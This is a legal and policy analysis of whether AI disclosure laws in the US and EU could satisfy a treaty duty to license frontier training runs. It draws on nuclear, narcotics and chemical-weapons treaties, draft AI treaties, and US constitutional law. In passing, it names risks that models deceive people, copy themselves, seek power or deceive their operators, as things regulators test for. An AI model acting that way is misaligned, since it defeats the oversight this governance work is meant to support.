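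Chinese companies at least have a published standard to aim for, which American companies lack. A technical document from February 2024, since followed by a national standard, lists 31 risks. A company must put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to 90 percent of them. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, and commercial or personal rights. The document also tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

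For public release, the Chinese system has all five elements of a licence in practice, though not in its text. Officials decide on each service before launch, judge its substance, and can order a provider to suspend it. Providers that launch without clearance also risk enforcement. In 2024, a local office in Chongqing ordered a company to stop offering a chatbot that had skipped the assessment.

Much less is known about refusals. The CAC publishes the names of services that have passed, 346 by the end of March 2025, but no list of those that failed. Some applications may never get an answer. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that applications from Apple and Alibaba had stalled at the regulator, and its sources blamed the trade dispute with the United States. If they were right, the regulator can hold up a product for reasons unrelated to its safety, without having to issue a refusal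 that anyone could challenge.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Companies therefore do not need the CAC's approval for a training run of any size or for a model they keep for their own use. A licensing treaty would mainly cover these two activities. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI but did not require approval for training.

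### Discretion and a treaty duty

If a treaty required approval before large training runs, neither government could rely on what it has now, because American export law and the Chinese filing process apply only when someone outside the developer, or a foreigner inside it, gets access to the model. A treaty requiring approval before release would be a closer call. Governments can usually choose how to implement a treaty, so an official's consent by telephone might be enough if no dangerous model ever reached the public without it.

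One reason is that officials can give up this kind of control as easily as they took it. The Commerce Department imposed its requirement with one letter and removed it with another 18 days later. A president can revoke Executive Order 14409 with a signature. China's practice is more settled, but it too depends on the regulator continuing to demand more than the written procedure requires. A treaty partner that had limited its own companies in return would have few commitments to which it could hold either government. It would also be awkward for the United States to present an order as its licensing system when the order's text states that it does not create one.

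A similar problem arose in EU law when Belgium argued that it was complying with European rules on the approval of vehicles and tractors because its officials followed them in practice, even though it had not written them into national law. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1980, holding that a state does not properly fulfil its obligations through administrative practices that the authorities can change at will and that get too little publicity. The ruling binds only EU members, and international law in general has no rule as strict, but drafters of a licensing treaty would have good reason to include one.

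The Court's point about publicity would matter even more for AI. "Is informed" letters are normally private. Other governments learned of the June 12 letter because Anthropic announced it, and could read it because Bloomberg published the text four days later. They cannot read the August framework, and the benchmark used to decide which models it covers is classified. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to tell the treaty's organisation what laws and administrative measures it has adopted. A similar clause in an AI treaty would require the United States to hand over the August framework, which it has refused to make public.

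Other parties would also need to see individual decisions, since a government might approve everything its own companies proposed. They could learn from China's published list which services had passed, but not which had failed or why. For the United States, they would have to rely on what companies chose to announce.

A government could fix some of this by publishing its standards, reporting each approval and refusal to the other parties, and promising not to drop the system without notice. Legal authority is a harder problem for the United States, because a developer that refused a request could force the government to defend its reading of export law in court. If the government lost, its control over releases would largely disappear, and it would need a new statute, such as those already proposed in Congress, to get it back.

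## Whether disclosure laws would satisfy a treaty duty to license

Governments have already agreed by treaty to license nuclear reactors, opium farms and drug factories. Since 2023, several groups have drafted treaties for frontier AI, some with numbered articles and thresholds. Depending on the draft, a state would have to prohibit training runs, regulate them, pause them or submit them to foreign inspectors. Disclosure laws could therefore come fairly close to satisfying one draft while falling far short of another.

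### Licensing clauses in existing treaties

The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the Centre for International Law's unofficial text of the treaty on civil nuclear power plants, contains the clearest duty to license. Article 7 requires each country's legal framework to provide for "a system of licensing" and "the prohibition of the operation of a nuclear installation without a license". The framework must also provide for inspections and for enforcing the terms of licences, "including suspension, modification or revocation".

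The nuclear convention does not mention refusal. Article 2 defines a license as "any authorization granted by the regulatory body to the applicant" to take responsibility for a plant. A sister treaty on spent fuel (reproduced in the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex) defines it even more broadly, as "any authorization, permission or certification granted by a regulatory body". A government looking for an easy way to comply might argue that a stamped receipt is a certification. That argument fails under the nuclear convention because Article 19 requires the initial authorization to rest on "an appropriate safety analysis" and on tests of the finished plant. A regulator that had to authorize every plant, whatever the analysis showed, would not be basing its decision on the analysis.

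National regulators make all the decisions under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The other parties only review each country's reports, at meetings no more than three years apart. The United States joined in 1999, relying on reactor licensing that Congress had created in the 1950s, so existing law can count as compliance if it contains what the treaty requires.

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 (United Nations, 1964) is more detailed. Under Article 29, the parties "shall require that the manufacture of drugs be under licence", unless a state enterprise does the manufacturing. *Legal Aspects of International Drug Control* explains in its chapter *Manufacture and Importation of Drugs* that a company needs a licence both to manufacture drugs and to use particular premises for it. It also needs periodic permits for the kinds and amounts of drugs it makes. Australia's implementing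 law, *Narcotic Drugs No. 53* (Australian Government, 1967), accordingly has a manufacturer's licence in one section and a permit in another. For AI, the equivalents would be separate permissions for the developer, the data centre and each training run.

The Single Convention also shows how national licensing can be combined with international approval. Each government licenses its own growers and manufacturers. But under Article 24, a country that wants to start exporting opium must first notify an international body, which may approve or recommend against it. For exports of up to five tons a year, other parties may buy the opium once the country has given notice. Above five tons, they may buy it only if a United Nations council has approved. The drafters knew the difference between notice and approval, since they used both in one article.

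The Chemical Weapons Convention has the loosest general wording. According to the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, states must adopt the "necessary measures" in their own law. *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from the London verification group VERTIC, adds that states must regulate and oversee chemical activities so that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes. These requirements largely let each government choose its methods. India's law (its statement of objects is reproduced on Indian Kanoon) created a national authority to collect data and check companies' declarations, and it relies partly on compulsory registration.

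The treaty's wording is stricter for the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. A facility that makes more than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes "shall be approved by the State Party", according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's verification annex. Less dangerous chemicals need only declarations. The Australian act that implements the treaty keeps the two duties separate, with revocable permits in one division and notifications in another (Australian Government 1994).

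### What the AI drafts would require

The most detailed draft AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under Article IV, each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a government must report each run to an international technical body before it starts and include all the code and data. The run then needs "explicit approval from inspectors representing the U.S. and the PRC", in writing and on site. Either inspector may refuse or require changes, and the technical body can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities.

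Article IV's approval requirement is stricter than reactor licensing, but the inspectors make the decision, not the national regulator. A British licence for a British training run would therefore not count as approval. Britain would still need a domestic law to ban and penalise training runs started without the inspectors' consent, because a company that started one would otherwise break no British rule.

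An earlier version of the MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Under that version, an international agency reviews the training run, which is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, although governments may appeal against excessive delay. The later text replaced this rule with a veto for each of two governments.

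The other proposals leave more to national authorities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" built on audits. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would evaluate each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". A developer would have to convince the institutes that its model was safe enough but would not need their permission to start training.

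*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and "regulate" it between 10^21 and 10^24. In that range, developers "must show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The draft does not specify whether they must show this before training starts or who may refuse them. A state could comply by licensing developers, but perhaps also by auditing them.

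*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation to certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". National authorities would issue the licences. Scholefield and colleagues report that under the scheme, firms that train models above 10^24 FLOP would need a licence, and cloud companies would refuse to serve firms without one. A country with lax rules would lose its certificate. As Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise the scheme in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, certified countries could then refuse to import that country's AI products or to sell it specialised chips. The larger opium exporters face a similar penalty under the Single Convention.

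| Draft | Thresholds (FLOP) | Duty for runs that remain legal | Who decides on a run | Military runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval from 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Report and wait for written approval | US and Chinese inspectors | Covered |
| If Anyone Builds It | Same | Report and wait 30 days or longer | An international agency | Covered |
| Scholefield and colleagues | For the institutes to set | Audits during development, pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing | Ideally covered |
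| Miotti | Regulation from 10^21, ban above 10^24 | Show compliance with safeguards | Left open | Covered by the ban |
| Trager and colleagues | Licence above 10^24 | Hold a national licence | National authorities, whose rules an international body certifies | Excluded |

MIRI's approval band ends at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American laws' threshold and a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Every model that the American laws cover would therefore be illegal under the MIRI and Miotti drafts, and no run that needed approval would be large enough for those laws to apply. The EU's basic documentation duties overlap a little with the band, because the Commission's guidelines treat models above roughly 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose.

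It is fairer to test the disclosure laws against a simpler treaty that obliges each party to require a licence for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. Parties could adopt such a treaty directly or reach it by loosening a stricter one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts with a MIRI-style cap and envisions raising it step by step.

### The argument that disclosure laws fall short

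The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A duty to license requires a state to make unlicensed activity unlawful and to give some authority the power to refuse a licence.
2. No disclosure law in the United States or the EU, including the two that take effect in January 2027, gives any authority that power over training.
3. A state with only those laws would therefore not meet the duty.

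The first premise concerns how to read a treaty. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law. In ordinary usage, a person who needs a licence needs permission from somebody who could withhold it. The treaty's purpose supports this reading, since a duty to license training would do little good if officials could not refuse to license a run.

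The result could still be different if the drafters defined a licence to include registration, because that definition would control. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters also consider how the parties later apply the treaty. If several governments reported filing systems as their licensing laws and nobody objected for years, their practice might shift the accepted meaning. A state that wanted the others to adopt real licensing would have to object early.

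The second premise holds for all four laws. New York and Illinois don't let officials reject a filing on safety grounds, California has no filing rule, and the EU lets developers begin training without permission.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, domestic obstacles would not excuse a failure to license. If Congress refused to pass a licensing act, or a court struck one down, the United States would still be in breach. It would have to address that risk before joining, by entering a reservation if the treaty allowed one or by negotiating an exception. The Single Convention has such an exception for criminal penalties, which each party adopts "subject to its constitutional limitations", but has none in its clause on licensing manufacturers.

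### New York's filing rule and the EU's power of recall

Someone arguing that existing American law satisfies the duty would start with New York's filing rule, which makes development without a filing unlawful. Federal lawyers could add that the Administrative Procedure Act counts a registration as a license.

One party's statutes do not determine what a treaty's words mean. If they did, each government could weaken its obligations by defining the terms itself. The nuclear convention's definition requires a regulator to grant the license. New York's office does not grant permission, and a company may proceed once it has filed and paid. New York's rule also applies only within the state, while a treaty normally binds a country across its whole territory under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention.

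The Commission's power to recall models supports a better objection, because the Commission can use it on substantive grounds. If the treaty required approval only before release, the EU could argue that every provider already sells only as long as the Commission allows it.

That argument has some force for release, although a model can go on sale unless the Commission objects. It is much weaker for training. The Single Convention requires licences for making drugs and, in a separate article, for trading in them, so a country that controlled every pharmacy but let anyone make heroin would not comply. Similarly, power over the European market does not fulfil a duty to license training, which may cause harm before the model reaches any market.

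The EU's powers fit the treaty recommended by Scholefield and colleagues much better. The Commission can already evaluate a model with access to its weights and demand that a provider reduce a serious risk, but it lacks a clear power to pause development.

### Equivalent effects and equivalent measures

A government might concede that it has no licensing law but argue that its system works just as well, because companies publish safety plans, report incidents and listen when officials contact them. It might add that the form of the system should not matter if no dangerous training run has gone ahead.

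The difference between disclosure and licensing matters when the treaty prescribes a method. A state can defend any measure that works under wording such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's "necessary measures". But if the treaty requires a licensing system, a state without one is in breach even if its disclosure law gets good results. The state would also struggle to prove those results, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that officials could have stopped one.

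US government lawyers have applied this distinction strictly. In 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced that it would register more growers of cannabis for research, who could distribute it only with the agency's written approval. The Single Convention requires the responsible agency to "purchase and take physical possession" of such crops, even if supervision might seem to achieve everything the treaty is for. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that supervision was not an adequate substitute, and the DEA later changed its rules.

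International courts can also reject substitutes. In the *Avena* case (2004), the International Court of Justice required the United States to review the convictions of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. The court let the United States choose how to do this, but held that the clemency process, as then practised, was not enough on its own.

Chemical weapons law is a more lenient example. The treaty requires Schedule 1 facilities to have state approval, but under long-standing Commerce Department regulations, a facility that has filed its yearly declaration counts as approved unless the department tells it otherwise within 30 days. If a notice-and-wait rule can count as approval, a similar rule for training runs might satisfy a loosely worded AI treaty. A disclosure law alone would not, because New York's office, unlike the Commerce Department, has no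 power to say no.

The drafters could avoid the problem by requiring "licensing or equivalent measures". Diplomats like such phrases because they let countries with different legal systems sign the same text. Whether disclosure would then be enough depends on who judges equivalence and by what standard. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, for example, requires an importing country to accept an exporting country's measures as equivalent only if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The main treaty on ship safety lets a government approve alternative equipment if it is satisfied that the alternative is at least as effective, but it must send the details to an international organisation.

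Disclosure laws would probably fail by either standard, because a licensing system can prevent a particular training run and an equivalent would have to be able to do the same. But if each government judged its own equivalence without review, almost any law might pass, including California's. Miotti's phrase "appropriate regulations and safeguards" comes close to setting such a standard. A large developer with a published safety plan and a clean audit could plausibly claim to have shown what that clause requires, if the clause applied to a run of its size.

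### A training run in New York

An example makes the gap clearer. Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue begins a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a data centre in New York on March 1, 2027. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, also operates in California, and plans to release the model in Europe and the United States on September 15.

If the company uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that in practice, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The run then takes 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, and finishes on July 24. It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on the third day and the American threshold of 10^26 near the end of March. But the American laws apply from the start because they count intended compute.

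| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who learns what | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 1 | The company plans the run | New York's office already has the company's names, owners and contacts. The Commission may receive notice that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP | Nobody on safety grounds. New York could penalize a missing filing |
| March 1 | Training begins | New York requires no new filing | Nobody on safety grounds |
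| By March 17 | Last date for the EU notice, on the Commission's reading of the Act | The Commission learns that the model meets the threshold | The Commission can ask questions, but its power over training is disputed |
| July 24 | Training ends and staff start using the model | No official, unless a reportable incident occurs | No state official |
| August to October | Internal use continues | California and New York receive summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, possibly after the release | No state official under these laws |
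| August and September | The company prepares the launch | Federal testers may get voluntary access. The EU's AI Office receives a report on risks and safeguards | Federal officials by persuasion or an export-control letter. The Commission by an urgent order, if it finds an apparent breach |
| September 15 | The model goes on sale | The public can read the transparency report | The Commission, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model in Europe |
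| After release | Problems emerge | New York hears of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California within 15 days | The Commission in Europe. In the United States, possibly a court under general law |

On March 1, no official in the table can refuse the run on the basis of the company's plans. The Commission is the most likely to know about the run, but the notice it receives includes the model's size, not the company's plans for keeping the model safe. If the company sent the states a quarterly summary of internal risks on July 23, the next might not arrive until late October, more than a month after the launch.

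If training required a licence, the company could not start until an authority had approved its application. It would have to explain its safeguards months earlier than under the disclosure laws, and an official who was not satisfied could withhold approval. Under the disclosure laws, the same official would have to find out about the training run, identify a breach and then look for a legal power to act.

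The example would look very different under the AI drafts. The cluster would cross MIRI's reporting threshold in about four minutes and its ban threshold in about seven hours. Miotti's ban starts at the same level, so both drafts would prohibit the run however good the company's safeguards were. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would allow the run to start, with audits during it. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the company would need a licence from an American authority. No such authority exists yet, so the United States would probably fail certification.

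### Duties the existing laws could help fulfil

The disclosure laws would be more useful for a licensing treaty's other duties, and they best match the duty to make declarations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries report national totals for Schedule 2 chemicals, according to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They also declare plants that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the past year or expect to in the next, according to another part of the same annex, copied in acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

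The EU could declare large models in a similar way. Providers already notify the Commission when they know a model will cross the threshold, so it could compile the notices into a yearly declaration that included planned models. Britain does something similar for chemicals. According to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department, its national authority implements the chemical weapons treaty under a 1996 act and submits yearly declarations on plant sites. International inspectors then check these declarations. The AI Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable arrangements, although lawmakers might need to extend this to an international body.

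A notice under a disclosure law could come too late to satisfy the treaty duty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to declare a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before it starts operating. If an AI treaty set the same lead time, the company in the example would have had to declare its run by September 2, 2026. A notice due only after the company knows its compute total could easily come after that date.

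The United States would have less to contribute, because the reports go to state offices and contain little about individual training runs. New York could probably fill part of the gap by regulation. The federal government would still need a way to collect the information and learn about runs in other states.

Incident reports would help a government meet a duty to warn other governments. Miotti's draft includes an international hotline and requires developers to share evidence of dangerous development. California, New York and the EU already collect some of that evidence, though California's narrow definition of an incident apparently left out the attack on Hugging Face. Miotti's draft also requires whistleblower protections, which California's law partly provides.

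Audits are another partial match. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that accredited private bodies could check developers' security and management, while public institutes test the models. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Neither the Illinois requirement nor the Commission's power guarantees an audit during every large training run.

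The EU's emergency powers are split in the same way as the rest of its law. Miotti's draft would require states to show that they can stop a training run at about the time it crosses the limit, or cut off access to a dangerous model. The Commission could use its power to withdraw a model to cut off access within Europe. No government covered by these laws has a clear statutory power to stop a training run at that point.

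None of the four laws requires companies to declare their chips. Miotti's draft would require states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. Scher and colleagues would require a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Without such an inventory, the other parties could check the training runs a government declared but would struggle to find undeclared ones.

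MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its full draft at once. Its *Summary* of the agreement describes a path in which the United States and China first track their AI hardware domestically and agree to limited transparency. They would later tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only then negotiate binding limits. Neither country has a national law that requires companies to report planned runs, so each government would need another way to learn of its companies' runs before it could tell the other.

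## What a US approval power would need in constitutional and administrative law

If the United States joined a treaty that required licences for large training runs, a federal official would need the legal power to refuse one. No official has that power today. Congress could create it, but the Constitution and administrative law would affect how the licence worked. The First Amendment is the most serious obstacle, and it is a greater obstacle to a licence to release a model than to a licence to train one.

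### Authority from Congress

A president cannot set up a licensing system alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

Congress almost certainly has the power to license training. It may regulate economic activity that affects trade between the states, even when each instance is local. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid patients in California to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use. Regulating a training run on a hundred thousand chips would be easier to justify, even if the developer never sells the model.

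An agency that claimed this power under an older statute would face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and in 2015 the agency interpreted this as permission to push utilities from coal towards gas and renewables. The Court held that the agency needed clear authorization for a change of that size and did not have it. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes.

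Mark and Scher, in their 2025 study of approval rules, are certain that AI licensing would count as a major question, citing the more than $100 billion that private investors put into AI in 2024. An agency could reply that licensing a handful of companies is much narrower than reorganizing the power grid, and that courts usually defer more to the executive on national security. The national security argument has looked weaker since February 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency-powers law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorize tariffs.

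No existing statute fits well. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs. Mark and Scher think the act might still support a reporting duty for cloud companies, which would help meet a treaty's declaration requirements. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, and it contains no clear power to forbid a company to train or publish a model.

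The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency-powers law from the tariff case, mentions licences, but for dealings in which a foreign person has an interest. It also bars controls on "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review, a company that sued over the June export letter has argued that Anthropic's Fable 5 falls under that exception.

Congress would therefore have to pass a new act that guides the agency's choices. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required an "intelligible principle" in any statute that gives the executive rulemaking power. This test is easy to meet. The Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it declined to tighten the test. An act that told an agency to refuse training runs posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would very probably meet it.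 The major questions doctrine is a stronger reason to draft the act carefully. If Congress wants the agency to be able to refuse training, block the release of weights and suspend a licence, the act should name each of those powers.

### Whether a model is speech

Courts are most suspicious of speech rules that require permission to publish, so developers would argue that a model or its code is speech.

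*Bernstein*, the most famous precedent Mark and Scher cite, has no legal force, though they write as if it still bound courts in the Ninth Circuit. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules, and the appeals court never issued a new ruling.

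Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange information about programming. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The Second Circuit took a similar approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) and upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs.

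Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Engineers read and discuss training code, but nobody conveys an idea to a colleague by listing a model's parameters. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The *Bernstein* panel left undecided whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher say it refused protection. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

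Regulation of a model's outputs is harder for the government to defend, because people read them. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as the amplified speech of the human user, while denying that the model has speech rights of its own. TechFreedom, a think tank that is usually sceptical of technology regulation, argues that outputs are protected speech and that most current proposals to regulate them would fail in court. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's replies as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

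If courts protect outputs, the government's burden depends on why it restricts them. A rule aimed at the content of speech must usually survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A rule with another aim faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. According to Mark and Scher, either standard may apply to safety tests, depending on what is tested. Intermediate scrutiny may apply to a test for whether a model seeks power or deceives its operators, because that is conduct, but strict scrutiny may apply to a test for whether it gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, because the result depends on the content of its answers.

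They think the government could meet even the stricter standard. Their main authority is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. The analogy is strained because that ban covered help given in coordination with groups on a government list, and a company that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with anybody. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently in the groups' favour.

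*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is probably more useful to the government. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that forced the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or lose its American market. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to prevent the collection of Americans' data, a national security reason that did not depend on what users said. Congress could try to build a similar record about model theft and autonomous cyberattacks. But the Court limited its ruling to the facts, which included control by a foreign adversary, and most frontier developers who needed an American licence would be American.

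A licence to train is easier to defend than a licence to release, because running chips in a data centre conveys no message. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore where prostitution took place, because the law targeted conduct unrelated to the books. Developers would cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. Computing power is arguably to a language model what ink is to a newspaper, and a licence would also single out a few large companies. But Minnesota had no good reason to tax newspapers differently from other businesses, whereas Congress could point to risks that smaller models do not pose.

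### When a release licence becomes a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a ban that officials or judges impose on speech before it is published, and courts presume that it is invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher would require the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm before it enforced a ban on publishing AI research. That phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion in that case, so the test is less settled than they suggest.

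Mark and Scher regard a licensing scheme as a milder, administrative kind of prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has the right procedures. The main source for those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. The Court overturned his conviction and held that a censor may delay a film only under three conditions:

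- The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
- Any delay before the court rules must be short and fixed in advance.
- The court must decide promptly.

Six years later, the Court set time limits for the second and third conditions in a case about obscene photographs that customs officers had seized. The government had 14 days to start a court case and 60 days to finish it.

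If a court applied *Freedman* in full to the release of AI models, the licence requirement would be much weaker. The licensing office would have a few weeks to approve a model or sue to block its release. If it did neither, the developer could release the model. The office would also bear the burden of proof, which in ordinary licensing falls on the applicant. The result would resemble the 30-day rule for drug trials, with a judge making the final decision, and it might not satisfy a treaty that required the regulator's affirmative consent.

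Later cases require less of regulators. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about a licensing law for adult businesses, three justices in the lead opinion kept *Freedman*'s time limits and prompt court review. They dropped the requirement that the city go to court and carry the burden of proof, because Dallas was not judging the content of particular films or books. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system for events in parks did not need any of the *Freedman* procedures, because its rules had nothing to do with what people said there.

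Mark and Scher's summary overstates the safeguards that some licensing schemes need and understates those that others need. They list a burden on the government among the requirements for any administrative prior restraint, which *FW/PBS* suggests is too strict for many licences. They also write that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards, but the Court in *Thomas* still asked whether the permit rules contained adequate standards and allowed judicial review. Officials with unlimited discretion could punish companies whose views they disliked. An approval rule would therefore need clearer standards than the June export letter, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless".

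An office that checked a developer's security, testing and shutdown procedures would look more like the Dallas licensing office, while one that read a model's answers and withheld approval because of them would look more like Maryland's film board. A licence to train is the safest in court, because no expressive work exists yet for anyone to censor, but officials deciding whether to grant it would have the least evidence about what the model can do.

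### Challenges to disclosure laws

Congress would still face the First Amendment if it required only disclosure, because a law that makes a company publish information compels it to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts choose among three standards. Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. For commercial speech, courts can apply a middle test from *Central Hudson* and consider whether the law goes further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures, and most laws survive it.

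An early test case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient test. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in June, when Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote.

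Requirements to publish safety plans might be harder to defend than requirements to publish data summaries. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. California's SB 53 likewise requires a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, which is more a judgment than a fact. In the state's favour, developers write their own plans under SB 53, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may make companies disclose policies they already have.

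A licence application would ask for judgments similar to those in the reports on children's risks, but in more detail. Keeping the application confidential would help, but perhaps not enough, since those reports would also have gone to the state and not to the public.

### Notice, reasons and speed

The Administrative Procedure Act would entitle a refused applicant to prompt notice and at least a brief explanation. The applicant could then ask a court to set the refusal aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency fails that test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that the evidence contradicts.

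A refusal to allow training would rest on forecasts, and the Supreme Court said in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its reactor licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no significant radiation, and the Court accepted the assumption despite serious uncertainty. *Loper Bright* does not change this, because it concerns the interpretation of statutes, not scientific judgment.

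The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process adds protection, but under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) only for those with a "legitimate claim of entitlement". A first-time applicant may therefore have little protection and a licence holder a good deal. Mark and Scher worry that a developer could claim an entitlement because of the money it had already spent preparing to train. They advise Congress to state when the entitlement begins and to make licences expire. Expiry would help less than they suppose, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application.

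An agency must normally give a licence holder a hearing before revoking the licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. The hearing can come later in an emergency, as when the Court in 1908 let Chicago seize and destroy food that inspectors thought rotten. The Administrative Procedure Act has a similar exception for public health and safety, so an agency could suspend a dangerous model's licence immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

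Fines could be harder to impose than suspensions. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties against them. Congress would be safer if it let the AI agency sue for penalties in federal court.

A developer might also demand compensation for a refusal or for the loss of its trade secrets, an issue Mark and Scher set aside. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court ruled that a pesticide maker's safety data could be property, but that the government owed nothing for using data the company submitted after the law gave notice of that use. An AI licensing act should therefore state from the start who may see an application.

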